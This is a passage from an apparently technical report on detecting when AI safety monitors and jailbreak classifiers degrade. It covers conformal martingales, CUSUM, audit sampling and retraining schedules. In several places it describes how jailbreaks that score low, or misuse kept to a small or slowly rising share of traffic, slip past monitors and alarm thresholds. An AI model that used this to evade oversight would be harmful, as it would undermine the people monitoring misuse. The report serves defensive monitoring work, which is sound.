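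In practice, the kernel determines which changes an MMD detector finds with a realistic amount of data. If the kernel treats nearly all items as similar, or nearly all as different, the detector cannot distinguish real changes from noise. *NEWMA* (2018), which introduces a fast detector of this family, calls the choice of a good kernel a "notoriously difficult problem". Dilution is as serious as before, because if 0.5% of traffic changes, the MMD is 0.5% of what it would be if all traffic had changed.

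Computing time used to be another obstacle, because the test compares every pair of items, so doubling the window quadruples the work. Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, made the test fast enough for live streams by summarising older data. *NEWMA* and *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* replace each item with a short list of random features and compare the averages of those features, which gives approximately the same answer.

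The operator must choose a window length for both kinds of test. A test with a short window reacts quickly but misses small changes, while a long window takes time to fill with new data. The operator must also allow for repeated testing. A test at the 5% level on a fresh window every day gives a false alarm about every 20 days. Sliding windows overlap, so their results depend on one another. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that the tests are invalid without a correction for repetition, and that a simple correction makes them too conservative.

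### Conformal p-values

Betting methods are built for continuous testing. They begin by giving each item a score a_i for how strange it is, such as its distance from the nearest training example. The conformal p-value of the newest item, number n, is its rank among all the items so far:

p_n = ( number of items with a_i > a_n + θ × number with a_i = a_n ) / n

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the newest item counts as tied with itself. If two of ten items are stranger than the newest and no others tie with it, p is between 0.2 and 0.3.

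Items are exchangeable if every order is equally probable, as is always true of independent items from one unchanging distribution. The newest of ten exchangeable items is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, and θ spreads the p-value evenly within the range for that rank, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. It is also independent of the earlier p-values, because the order of the first nine items gives no information about the tenth item's rank.

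This removes the need to know the scores' usual distribution, because their p-values are uniform as long as that distribution stays the same, whatever it is. If unusual items then become more common, so do low p-values.

### Betting against uniformity

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that p-values will not be uniform. Volkhonskiy and colleagues describe a very simple bet: multiply the capital by 1.5 if p is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. For uniform p-values both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Any function f(p) that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 would also be fair. The capital after n items,

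S_n = f(p_1) × f(p_2) × ... × f(p_n)

is a test martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value while nothing changes.

A gambler with fair bets is unlikely to become rich. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching c, and let q be the probability of ever getting there. The expected capital can't exceed the starting value of 1, but it is at least q × c. So

P( S_n ever reaches c ) ≤ 1/c

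By Ville's inequality, a detector that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the stream, however often the operator checks it.

Even fair bets shrink the typical gambler's capital. One win and one loss multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after 1,000 normal items it is typically around 10^−62. The capital keeps shrinking until a change occurs, so later changes take longer to detect. If a change after those 1,000 items makes 80% of p-values fall below 0.5, the capital starts to grow by about 20% per item, but it needs about 800 items to reach 100.

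### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts with bets

CUSUM's reset solves this problem for betting too. Instead of the capital itself, the detector tracks how far it has grown since its lowest point:

C_n = f(p_n) × max( C_(n−1), 1 )

Taking logarithms gives the earlier CUSUM recursion, with log f(p) as the evidence from each item, except that the reset comes one step later. In the example, C reaches 10,000 about 50 items after the change, no matter how many normal items came before.

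The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses a sum where CUSUM uses a maximum:

R_n = f(p_n) × ( R_(n−1) + 1 )

R can be thought of as the combined capital of a group of gamblers, with a new gambler joining before every item with a capital of 1. If the bets are fair, the expected total equals the number of gamblers who have joined. The expected number of gamblers when R first reaches c must therefore be at least c, so the average run length is at least c items. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, who can't have more than the whole group, so its average run length is also at least c. *Testing randomness* (2019) derives CUSUM's guarantee from that of Shiryaev-Roberts in this way.

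A detector that restarts can still be slow to detect a change, because each new item joins the group against which later items are ranked. After a while, the new distribution looks normal. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) call this decay in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*. They simulated 1,000 coin tosses with a 50% chance of heads, followed by 1,000 with a 60% chance, and the evidence of a change grew more slowly or stopped growing during the second half. Page-Hinkley's running mean has the same weakness.

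### When to retrain a wine model

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests detectors that decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The models predict each wine's quality rating from its measurements. In each of 1,000 simulations, the team trained a model on 1,000 white wines, then ran the detectors on 1,000 other white wines followed by 1,000 red ones.

The alarm threshold was 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev-Roberts. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm.

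| Score for each wine | Plain martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, signed error | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Multilayer perceptron, absolute error | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Random forest, signed error | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Random forest, absolute error | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Support vector regression, signed error | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Support vector regression, absolute error | 720 | 721 | 562 |
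| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The choice of score matters far more than the choice of procedure. Signed errors show whether a model rates wines too high or too low, and discarding the sign made detection slower for every model. With absolute errors from support vector regression, CUSUM raised no alarm on the red wines in at least a quarter of the simulations.

The plain martingale does well here because the normal stretch was short and the bets were cautious. Vovk and colleagues divided the capital between betting on low p-values, betting on high ones and not betting, and redistributed 1% of it at each step. With this strategy, the capital typically shrinks by a factor of only about 50 over 1,000 normal items. Over 10,000 normal items, it would shrink by a factor of about 10^17, and the plain martingale would fall far behind.

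The score that detected the change fastest, the distance to the nearest training wine, ignores the labels and the model's predictions. It shows that red wines differ from white ones, but it would raise the same alarm if the model rated red wines perfectly. Vovk and colleagues note that scores based on the model's errors won't detect a moderate covariate shift that the model handles well, which is appropriate because the model then needs no retraining. But these scores require a label for every item, so a safety monitor's items would each have to be audited. The switch to red wine also changed every item at once, so the delays of 29 to 88 items don't indicate how long it would take to detect a jailbreak in 0.5% of traffic.

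### The variable and fixed schedules

Vovk and colleagues propose two retraining policies that start from a target lifespan for the model, such as a million items. The operator splits the training data into three parts and builds three detectors. Each detector uses a model trained on two of the parts and processes the third part before live data. To catch changes soon after launch, the operator retrains early under either policy if two of the three plain martingales reach 100.

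The variable schedule has no planned retraining date and retrains when two of the three Shiryaev-Roberts statistics reach the target lifespan. Simulations without any change tested a single detector with a target of a million items. The mean time to an alarm was 1.125 million items, but the median was 781,000, and a quarter of the runs ended before 320,000. Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may be a problem if retraining takes planning.

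Under the fixed schedule, the operator sets a retraining date in advance and retrains earlier only on strong evidence. The operator retrains early if two of the three CUSUM statistics reach a threshold chosen by simulation. For a lifespan of a million items, a threshold of 400,000 gives each CUSUM a false-alarm probability below 1%. Since two must reach the threshold, the probability that this rule causes an unneeded early retraining is at most 1.5%. The martingales add at most 1.5%, for a total of at most 3%.

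The simulations also show how conservative CUSUM's general guarantee is. At a threshold of 400,000, only 820 of 100,000 runs had a false alarm within a million items. That implies an average run length of about 120 million items, 300 times the guaranteed minimum.

The fixed schedule includes an alarm, so an operator doesn't have to choose between a schedule and change detection. It would need different settings for a safety monitor, because a million items would take 27 years at 100 audits a day. A rule in an appendix to the paper covers the period between the early and late stages. It raises an alarm when CUSUM exceeds four times the number of items so far. In the paper's example, this period runs from about 1,000 items to 100,000. At 100 audits a day, that is from day 10 until almost three years after launch, so this rule would matter most.

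All these guarantees assume exchangeable items, but real traffic has daily cycles and bursts. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding items in shuffled batches. Shuffling a full day's audits would remove the difference between day and night but add up to a day's delay. It wouldn't remove differences between weekdays and weekends.

### An optimality result and its limits

The guarantees so far cover false alarms, not detection delay. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, September 2026) showed that existing conformal detectors can be very slow. In one example, the plain martingale's delay is at least about 9% of the number of items before the change, even though its bet suits the change perfectly. In another, the change makes the p-values cluster around the middle of their range while the detector bets on high ones. The bet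 keeps losing after the change, and the delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts grow at least as fast as the square root of γ, the average run length.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a fresh set of many different bets at every item, so that no losses carry over from normal data. Their detector also learns from recent p-values which ranks have become more common, and reorders the ranks so that its bets can exploit the pattern. The resulting delay is approximately

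ln γ / I

which is Lorden's limit for a detector that knows both distributions. When γ is very large, ignorance of the distributions therefore costs almost nothing.

The limit on false alarms holds for any exchangeable data, but the result on speed requires independent items and a single abrupt change after a long normal period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that some requirement of this kind on the normal period is unavoidable if the operator wants to limit the total probability of a false alarm. If the change comes after a fixed number of normal items, no detector with such a limit is guaranteed to catch every possible change, because it has too little data from the old distribution.

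As in the audit example, the formula is too rough to use as a forecast at practical values of γ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, I, measures only the information that the score retains. If jailbroken requests get the same scores as ordinary ones, I is zero and the result gives no guarantee.

The paper's simulations test a simpler version without the learned reordering. The data were normally distributed, with a rise of 1.2 standard deviations. The restarted detector and a mixture of bets without restarts each had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When the rise came after 2,000 items, the restarted detector caught it in every run, with a median delay of 34.5 items, while the mixture never caught it within 10,000 items. When the rise came after 250 items, the restarted detector caught it in 28% of the runs.

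The full version requires a lot of computation as written. At item t it updates about t²/2 bets, which is 50 million for the 10,000th item. That may be acceptable for 100 audits a day, but not for all of a service's traffic.

### A true alarm can still be harmless

A false-alarm guarantee applies only when the distribution stays the same. In the earlier example, harmless traffic in a new language changes the distribution, so the alarm is a true one, and setting the threshold at 100 or at a million would not prevent it. Podkopaev and Ramdas object to the methods of Vovk and colleagues for this reason, because a departure from exchangeability need not be harmful.

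Their alternative changes what counts as a false alarm. The operator chooses a measure of error and a tolerance, for example a rise of one percentage point. From labelled reference data, the detector calculates an upper confidence bound on the normal error rate. From labelled live data, it keeps updating a lower confidence bound on the current rate, using a method that remains valid under constant checking. It raises an alarm when

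lower bound on current error > upper bound on normal error + tolerance

If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ, no matter how much the traffic changes in other ways.

This stronger guarantee takes more labels. With 2,000 reference audits and a 2.5% risk of error, the simplest bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds three percentage points to the measured error rate, more than the two-point rise, from 1% to 3%, that the operator wants to catch. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that are tighter when variance is low. When the error rate drifts, their test, like DDM, uses the average error since monitoring began, so a late change takes longer to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average error so far. To reduce the delay in detecting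 late changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every item, as CUSUM does.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method for detecting harmful shifts without live labels. The method tracks the share of live items whose estimated error is above a threshold and raises an alarm when that share rises significantly, so its reliability depends on how accurate the error estimates are.

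## Which signals show that a monitor is failing

A change detector responds only to the numbers it receives. Its guarantees about false alarms and delay apply to that stream, even if the stream has little connection with the monitor's mistakes. The operator of a safety monitor has five main signals to choose from:

| Signal | Speed | Cost | Link to the monitor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text | Immediate | Low | Weak: topics and languages change for many harmless reasons |
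| Flag rate | Immediate | Almost none | Mixes the amount of misuse with both error rates, and new misses leave it unchanged |
| Scores | Immediate | Almost none | More detailed than the flag rate, but a confident miss looks like harmless traffic |
| Embeddings | Immediate | Moderate | Can reveal unfamiliar items that score low, but not whether the verdicts are wrong |
| Audited labels | Hours with a model, days or weeks with people | High | Direct, but only for the items in the sample |

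An embedding is the list of numbers that a classifier computes for an item just before its final score. Items that the classifier treats as similar have similar embeddings, so a new kind of prompt can have an unusual embedding even if its score is ordinary.

### Harmless changes and hidden damage

Text, flag rates, scores and embeddings can be tracked without labels, but any of them can change while the monitor works as well as before, and they may change little when it fails. Experiments outside AI safety show both problems.

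In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They then applied it to records from each later half-year. The records changed over time, but the model's accuracy hardly fell, so any alarm would have been unnecessary. Their detector, D3M, raised fewer of these alarms than the methods they compared it with.

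D3M uses disagreement among a model's own predictions as its warning signal. It draws many slightly different sets of predictions from the model, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual answers, and records the highest rate. It does this first on normal data and then on new data, and raises an alarm if the new rate is unusually high compared with the normal ones. The reasoning is that the predictions should diverge most on items for which the model's training gives no clear answer.

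Detectors can also miss a change that makes classifiers less accurate. CIFAR-10.1 imitates an older set of images, but classifiers make more errors on it. Nguyen and colleagues gave each detector 50 of its images and set the false-alarm rate at 10%. Five methods that compare distributions detected the change in 4% to 12% of trials, no better than chance, while D3M detected it in 74%.

Disagreement is a noisy signal in small samples. On heart-disease data, D3M's detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. Disagreement would also be of little use against a jailbreak that every version of a monitor confidently labels safe.

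*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tables of data, likewise found changes in income and hospital-readmission data without a loss of accuracy. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) add that the same change in the data can come from a different population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. For example, a safety monitor's detector might raise an alarm because an update has started cutting off long prompts, in which case retraining the monitor on the cut-off prompts would be the wrong repair.

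Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed change in older labeled data, then measuring how the model performs on the altered data. Translating test cases into a new language, as in the earlier example, is a simple version of this method. It can't test for a jailbreak that the operator has never seen, because there is nothing to reproduce.

### Scores from four safety classifiers

Leong tested a score-based detector on four safety classifiers. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters each, and Leong fine-tuned both on labelled prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

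Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage inside, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with suffixes generated by attack software. The detector used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Using 20 random seeds for each combination of classifier, kind of new prompt and window size gave 800 test cells.

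In 86.8% of the cells, the detector raised an alarm after the change and none on a paired stream of harmless prompts. Leong calls this "control-validated detection". With a window of 100, the average delay in these cells was 39.7 items. The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams, so the remaining cells failed because an alarm came before the change or on the harmless stream.

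The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting paraphrases took 28 items with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, but detecting attack suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. Detection was slowest for Llama Guard on Singlish, at 94 items. Operators can't assume that a detector tuned for one monitor will work equally well for another.

Leong's test measures a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy, so these results are weak evidence of whether the detector would catch a failing monitor. A monitor that works well gives the harmful prompts high scores, which changes its score distribution sharply and triggers the alarm quickly. A monitor that scores them like ordinary traffic produces much less change. A fast alarm in this test can therefore be a sign that the monitor is working.

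In the test on long texts, Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised an alarm after an average of 25 to 47 items, depending on the classifier, so Leong describes this part of the test as detecting the padding.

The test also replaced all of the traffic at once. In a separate simulation with a steady mixture of old and new prompts, the window test detected the change in 80% of streams only when new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. The silent jailbreak in the hypothetical service makes up 0.5% of traffic and also scores low.

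### False alarms on quiet and mixed traffic

The detector raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the harmless control streams for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. Each control stream had only 500 items, and the hypothetical service handles 20 times as many in a day. If the rates carried over, DeBERTa's detector would raise about two false alarms a day, and Text-Moderation's would raise one every two and a half days.

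Even those estimates may be optimistic, because the control streams all contained the same 500 prompts that Leong had used to set the thresholds. Those prompts came from a single source, and real traffic is more varied. Leong therefore built a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, computer code and creative writing, and ran DeBERTa's detector on it. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a representative sample of the mixture.

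Creative writing caused most of the trouble. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before the test. The remaining prompts scored low, but their distribution still differed enough to affect the detector. If the removed prompts were harmless, a surge in creative writing would be a harmful shift for this monitor, because it would raise the false positive rate. Recalibrating the detector on such traffic would stop the alarms, but the monitor would still flag harmless prompts. An operator should therefore audit the sample before using it as the reference.

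CUSUM's behaviour on the mixture is unclear. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

Leong also tried a scan martingale, a version of the betting methods described earlier. It starts a new bet at every item, keeps the 50 most recent bets, and raises an alarm when any of them grows past a shared threshold. With the same settings for all four classifiers, its false-alarm rate on quiet streams was between 0.0% and 1.0%, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the window test. But the quiet streams used to test the scan martingale reused the 500 scores that formed its reference, so they contained no new values.

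The scan martingale also missed more changes than the window test. In one experiment, when the share of shifted prompts rose to 20% over 50 items, the scan martingale detected the change in 13% of streams for Llama Guard and 30% for ShieldGemma, while the window test detected it in 97% and 100%. Because the scan martingale drops each bet after 50 items, it can't build up evidence of a small change over several days.

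The amount of reference data can matter as much as the choice of detector. When shifted prompts rose to 30% of DeBERTa's traffic, the window test caught the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. Leong first reported that another betting method was better at detecting such changes, but withdrew that finding after giving both detectors the same reference scores.

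### What embeddings add

A detector that tracks embeddings could in principle catch a jailbreak that scores low. Leong applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the embeddings of all four classifiers under three of the shifts. It detected the change in all 120 streams as soon as it had a full window of 100 new items. On data without a shift, it raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of windows, depending on the classifier, but each rate is based on only 30 windows.

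The detector responded in the same way to every shift and classifier, so the operator cannot judge from its delay how serious a change is. The tests used streams in which every prompt had changed, and a jailbreak in 0.5% of traffic would be far harder to detect.

Embeddings can also make two samples of the same data look different. They have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a small sample can easily contain accidental patterns. In another experiment, Leong split normal prompts at random into two groups and trained a simple classifier to tell their Text-Moderation embeddings apart. It reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. An operator who uses such a classifier to detect change should test it on items it hasn't trained on.

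### Five signals on toxic comments

Xin and colleagues tested whether several signals together would do better than one. Their system, DriftGuard, compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch in five ways:

- how much the text has changed, measured by short sequences of characters;
- how common and how severe attacks on people's identity are, according to human annotations;
- how uncertain the toxicity classifier is;
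- how toxic the classifier judges the comments to be, both on average and by the share it flags;
- how many comments are toxic but missed, as a share of all comments.

Two of these signals have two measurements each, so there are seven thresholds in all. DriftGuard updates the classifier if any measurement exceeds its threshold. This rule can catch failures that show up in only one measurement, but each added measurement raises the chance of a false alarm. If each measurement had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal batch, the combined chance would be about 7%. Xin and colleagues set most thresholds as operating choices and did not report how often the rule triggers an update when nothing has changed.

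In their first test, they trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site discussions, and applied it to comments from 2017. In their second, they trained it on Jigsaw, another collection, and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of examples people wrote to be difficult for hate-speech classifiers.

| Measurement | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Text change (threshold 0.30) | 0.0775, no | 0.2796, no |
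| Rate of identity attacks | +0.0325, yes | Not available |
| Severity of identity attacks | +0.0313, yes | Not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.0065, no | +0.2188, yes |
| Average toxicity score | −0.0007, no | +0.1409, yes |
| Share flagged as toxic | −0.0011, no | +0.1653, yes |
| Toxic but missed | +0.0123, yes | +0.1311, yes |

On Civil Comments, every measurement that crossed its threshold depended on human annotation. The four label-free signals (text, uncertainty, scores and flag rate) stayed below their thresholds while the classifier missed more toxic comments, so an operator with only those signals would have seen no reason to act. On DynaHate, the label-free signals responded, but the change was much larger, and the text measurement still stayed below its threshold.

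The "toxic but missed" signal was calculated from the true labels of the test data, which an operator generally wouldn't have during live use. Xin and colleagues suggest using substitutes in practice, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they did not test them. The signal also shrinks when harm is rare. Judging by the reported figures, about half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic. If only 1% of comments were toxic, the same loss of recall would raise the signal by about 0.00025, a twentieth of the threshold.

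After the alarm, Xin and colleagues updated the classifier with 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly from likely mistakes and uncertain cases. On Civil Comments, this raised recall from 0.8453 to 0.8777. On DynaHate, where recall had been only 0.7107, it reached 0.8523. Updating with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and non-toxic, gave a recall of 0.8501 on Civil Comments and 0.8171 on DynaHate.

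The Civil Comments gain looks real, since accuracy rose too and the false positive rate stayed near 21%, but the DynaHate gain is less impressive. Xin and colleagues set each classifier's flagging threshold to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, using old data for the old classifier and new data for the updated one, so some of the improvement may come from the threshold. The reported accuracy and miss rates also imply that the updated classifier wrongly flagged about 71% of non-toxic DynaHate comments, up from 63%. Neither test included a fixed schedule, so the results don't show that updating when the alarm went off worked better than updating on a schedule.

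### Tracking errors with a few human labels

An operator with labels can track the monitor's error rate directly, using the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier. The test can respond slowly because it uses the average error since launch. Suppose the normal error rate is 1%, the tolerance is one percentage point, and the rate jumps to 3% after 100 days. The average won't pass the 2% threshold for another 100 days, however many items the reviewers label each day.

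*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps this test but reduces the number of human labels it needs. A second model labels a large number of items, and people label a small number to correct that model's mistakes. The estimate is

estimated error = η × (error on the unlabelled items, according to the model) + (error on the human-labelled items, according to people) − η × (error on the human-labelled items, according to the model)

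The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. With η = 0, the estimate uses only human labels. Suppose η = 1 and the labelling model marks the monitor wrong on 4% of 1,500 items. People check 100 other items and find 3 errors, while the labelling model marks 5 on the same items. The model seems to overstate the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2%.

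The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the labelling model is poor. A good labelling model makes the estimate less variable, because it makes few mistakes on the human-labelled items and the estimate then depends mostly on the large unlabelled sample. But the method's confidence bounds are wider because they allow for estimates below 0 or above 1. If the labelling model is too weak, the wider bounds can cancel the benefit and delay the alarm.

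In the main experiments, each time step brought one human label and 15 unlabelled items. One experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

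A reduction of 30 human labels out of 530 is modest. Alarms came sooner with better labelling models. When the method adjusted η as it went, an alarm took 509 steps on average with the weakest model and 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Most of the delay remained in every case because the test still relied on the average since the start.

A second experiment gradually added noise to images. The error passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with the combined method and 800 with human labels alone. A method with no live labels never raised an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu estimate whether each verdict is correct, which can also provide a signal between audits, but they tested this only on simulated drift.

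The correction would be harder to make for a safety monitor than it was in these experiments. If people label 100 random items a day and the monitor gets 1% wrong, they find about one error a day. They would need weeks to learn whether the labelling model detects the monitor's typical mistakes, and longer for any particular kind of jailbreak.

### When labels arrive late

Audited labels show how a monitor performed in the past, because they arrive after a delay. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, point out that most drift detectors assume the correct label arrives with each item, when in practice experts need time to provide it. A fixed label delay of a week adds a week to the detection delay. In the audit example, where the better formula gave about 270 audits, an alarm that would have come in less than three days comes on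 the tenth day.

Late labels also limit scheduled retraining. If labels take a week, an operator who retrains the monitor on Monday has no labelled examples of the previous week's attacks to train it on. Faster labelling therefore helps both policies.

Xu and Klabjan combine late signals with early ones. Their system tracks the delayed error rate, the model's uncertainty, three measures of how far the inputs differ from the training data, and the change that newly labelled data would make to the model. It decides whether to retrain by a vote across these signals. Voting reduces false alarms from any one signal, but it can also override the only signal that is right. On Civil Comments, two of DriftGuard's five kinds of signal crossed their thresholds, so a simple majority vote would not have led to an update.

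For a safety monitor, it makes more sense to use the signals for different purposes. An early change in scores or embeddings can trigger an audit of the unusual items, which can then show whether the monitor needs repair. Regular audits must also continue, to look for failures that none of the early signals reveal.

Language models can shorten the wait for labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the percentage of viewed content that breaks a given rule. Human review took days to weeks, while a language model labels the sample in less than 24 hours at about 5% of the cost. People still check a random part of each sample because the labelling model can also go out of date.

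Pinterest found that its estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users. Dobi and colleagues note that some people don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The problem is worse for a misuse classifier, because a user whose jailbreak worked has no reason to complain. Complaints are more likely to reveal mistaken refusals than missed misuse.

### Why random audits find so few misses

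On an ordinary day, the hypothetical service receives 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor misses 10. A daily random audit of 100 items would find an average of one harmful item a day, and one that the monitor missed about every ten days. Reviewers would need about 140 harmful items to estimate the false negative rate to within five percentage points, and collecting them would take more than four months.

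Auditing the flags is much more productive. The monitor raises 140 flags a day, so reviewers could check all of them and learn exactly how many were mistaken. But they would learn nothing about misses, because a missed item has no flag.

Dobi and colleagues face the same shortage of violations, so they sample more heavily from items that a safety model scores highly. They then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts one-tenth as much. This weighting keeps the estimate accurate on average. In production, the uneven sampling raised the share of violations in the sample that reviewers saw by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the rule.

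Favoring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score made the uncertainty range 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the range 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled carried very large weights. With a much less informative score, the estimate stayed accurate on average, but its range became 63% wider.

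A safety monitor's operator has to choose the score carefully, because if it comes from the monitor under audit, the items that monitor confidently misses are the least likely to enter the sample. Suppose the silent jailbreak brings 50 extra harmful items a day, and all the missed items fall among the 5% of unflagged traffic with the highest scores. A daily audit of 100 items from that band would find about 12 misses, compared with 2 before the jailbreak, and the change would be obvious within a day or two. But if the jailbroken items score close to zero, the same audit would find none of them.

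It is safer to split the audits among items just below the threshold, items that a different model flags as suspicious, and random unflagged traffic. The random audits will find few misses, but they are the only ones that don't depend on a model detecting the problem.

A trusted model can label far more items than people can, which raises another difficulty. Let θ be the true share of harmful items in a sample, r the share of harmful items that the labelling model recognises, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly calls harmful. Dobi and colleagues give the measured share as

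measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the items that the model labels harmful are harmless. The hypothetical service is close to this case, because its 10 misses make up about 0.1% of the unflagged traffic.

Suppose a trusted model checks all the unflagged items, with r = 90% and f = 0.1%. On an ordinary day, it reports 19 misses, of which 9 are real. After the jailbreak, it reports about 64, of which 54 are real. The model greatly overstates the normal miss rate, but the increase is still clear, provided that it recognises the jailbreak. If people have measured r and f on a separate sample, the operator can correct the figure:

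true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

A small change in the labelling model could also look like a new attack. If f rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the reports would increase from 19 a day to about 58, with no change in the monitor or the traffic. When there is a sudden rise, Dobi and colleagues therefore label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real. For a safety monitor, this check takes little work, because people need to read only a few dozen items.

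### People who avoid sudden changes

Some people will change their behaviour slowly, or keep their misuse to a small share of traffic, so that no signal crosses its alarm threshold. A detector that accumulates evidence makes this harder. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM detected a steady 4% share of shifted prompts after about 930 items, while the window test needed a share of 20%. But 4% of the hypothetical service's traffic is 400 items a day, four times its normal amount of misuse, so misuse could rise well above normal and still stay below that level. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller shares but cause more false alarms. A frozen reference prevents gradual change from becoming the new normal, and random audits give people no threshold to stay under, although they find rare misuse slowly. Scheduled retraining doesn't depend on an alarm either, but it helps only if the new training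 data include examples of what the old monitor missed.

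## Retraining a jailbreak detector every week or every month

Testing a retraining schedule takes labelled traffic that covers many months. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The paper uses it to compare a misuse classifier that never changes with ones retrained every week, every month or every two months.

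### How the team built ten months of traffic

The team could not use a chatbot provider's own traffic because of privacy rules, so they combined three public sources. The harmless requests come from WildChat. Since WildChat also contains some jailbreaks, the team had a small open model answer every request. They read the 1,200 requests whose answers a moderation tool flagged as toxic and found 54 jailbreaks.

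About 900 of the jailbreaks are prompts that people posted on forums such as Reddit and Discord. The team checked the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an earlier collection and kept only a third.

The other 3,000 are partly simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on whether they worked. Each template had a gap for a harmful request. The team recovered 76 templates and their vote counts from archived copies of the site, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half of the draws simulate novices, who choose a template with probability proportional to its net votes. The rest simulate experienced users, who favour templates whose votes are rising fastest. The team filled each gap with a different request so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

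The timing of most jailbreaks in the dataset therefore depends on a guess about how people choose them. The sampling also makes the task easier, because the 3,000 prompts come from so few templates that each appears about 40 times on average, and a classifier that has learned a template will keep receiving prompts built from it. Jailbreaks are also far more common than in ordinary traffic. They make up one prompt in six, while one item in 100 is harmful at the hypothetical service.

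Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of the classifier or don't adapt to it. The dataset covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that can be used with any harmful request. The correct label for a given prompt never changes, so the dataset contains covariate shift and perhaps some label shift, although the team calls it "concept drift".

### A classifier trained once

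The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on the first month of labelled data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

At the hypothetical service, which receives 100 harmful items a day, that would raise misses from one every five days to five or six a day. Even at the end of the nine months, a random audit of 100 items a day would find one of these misses only about every 18 days. The number of daily flags would fall by five over the nine months, a drop too gradual to distinguish from normal variation.

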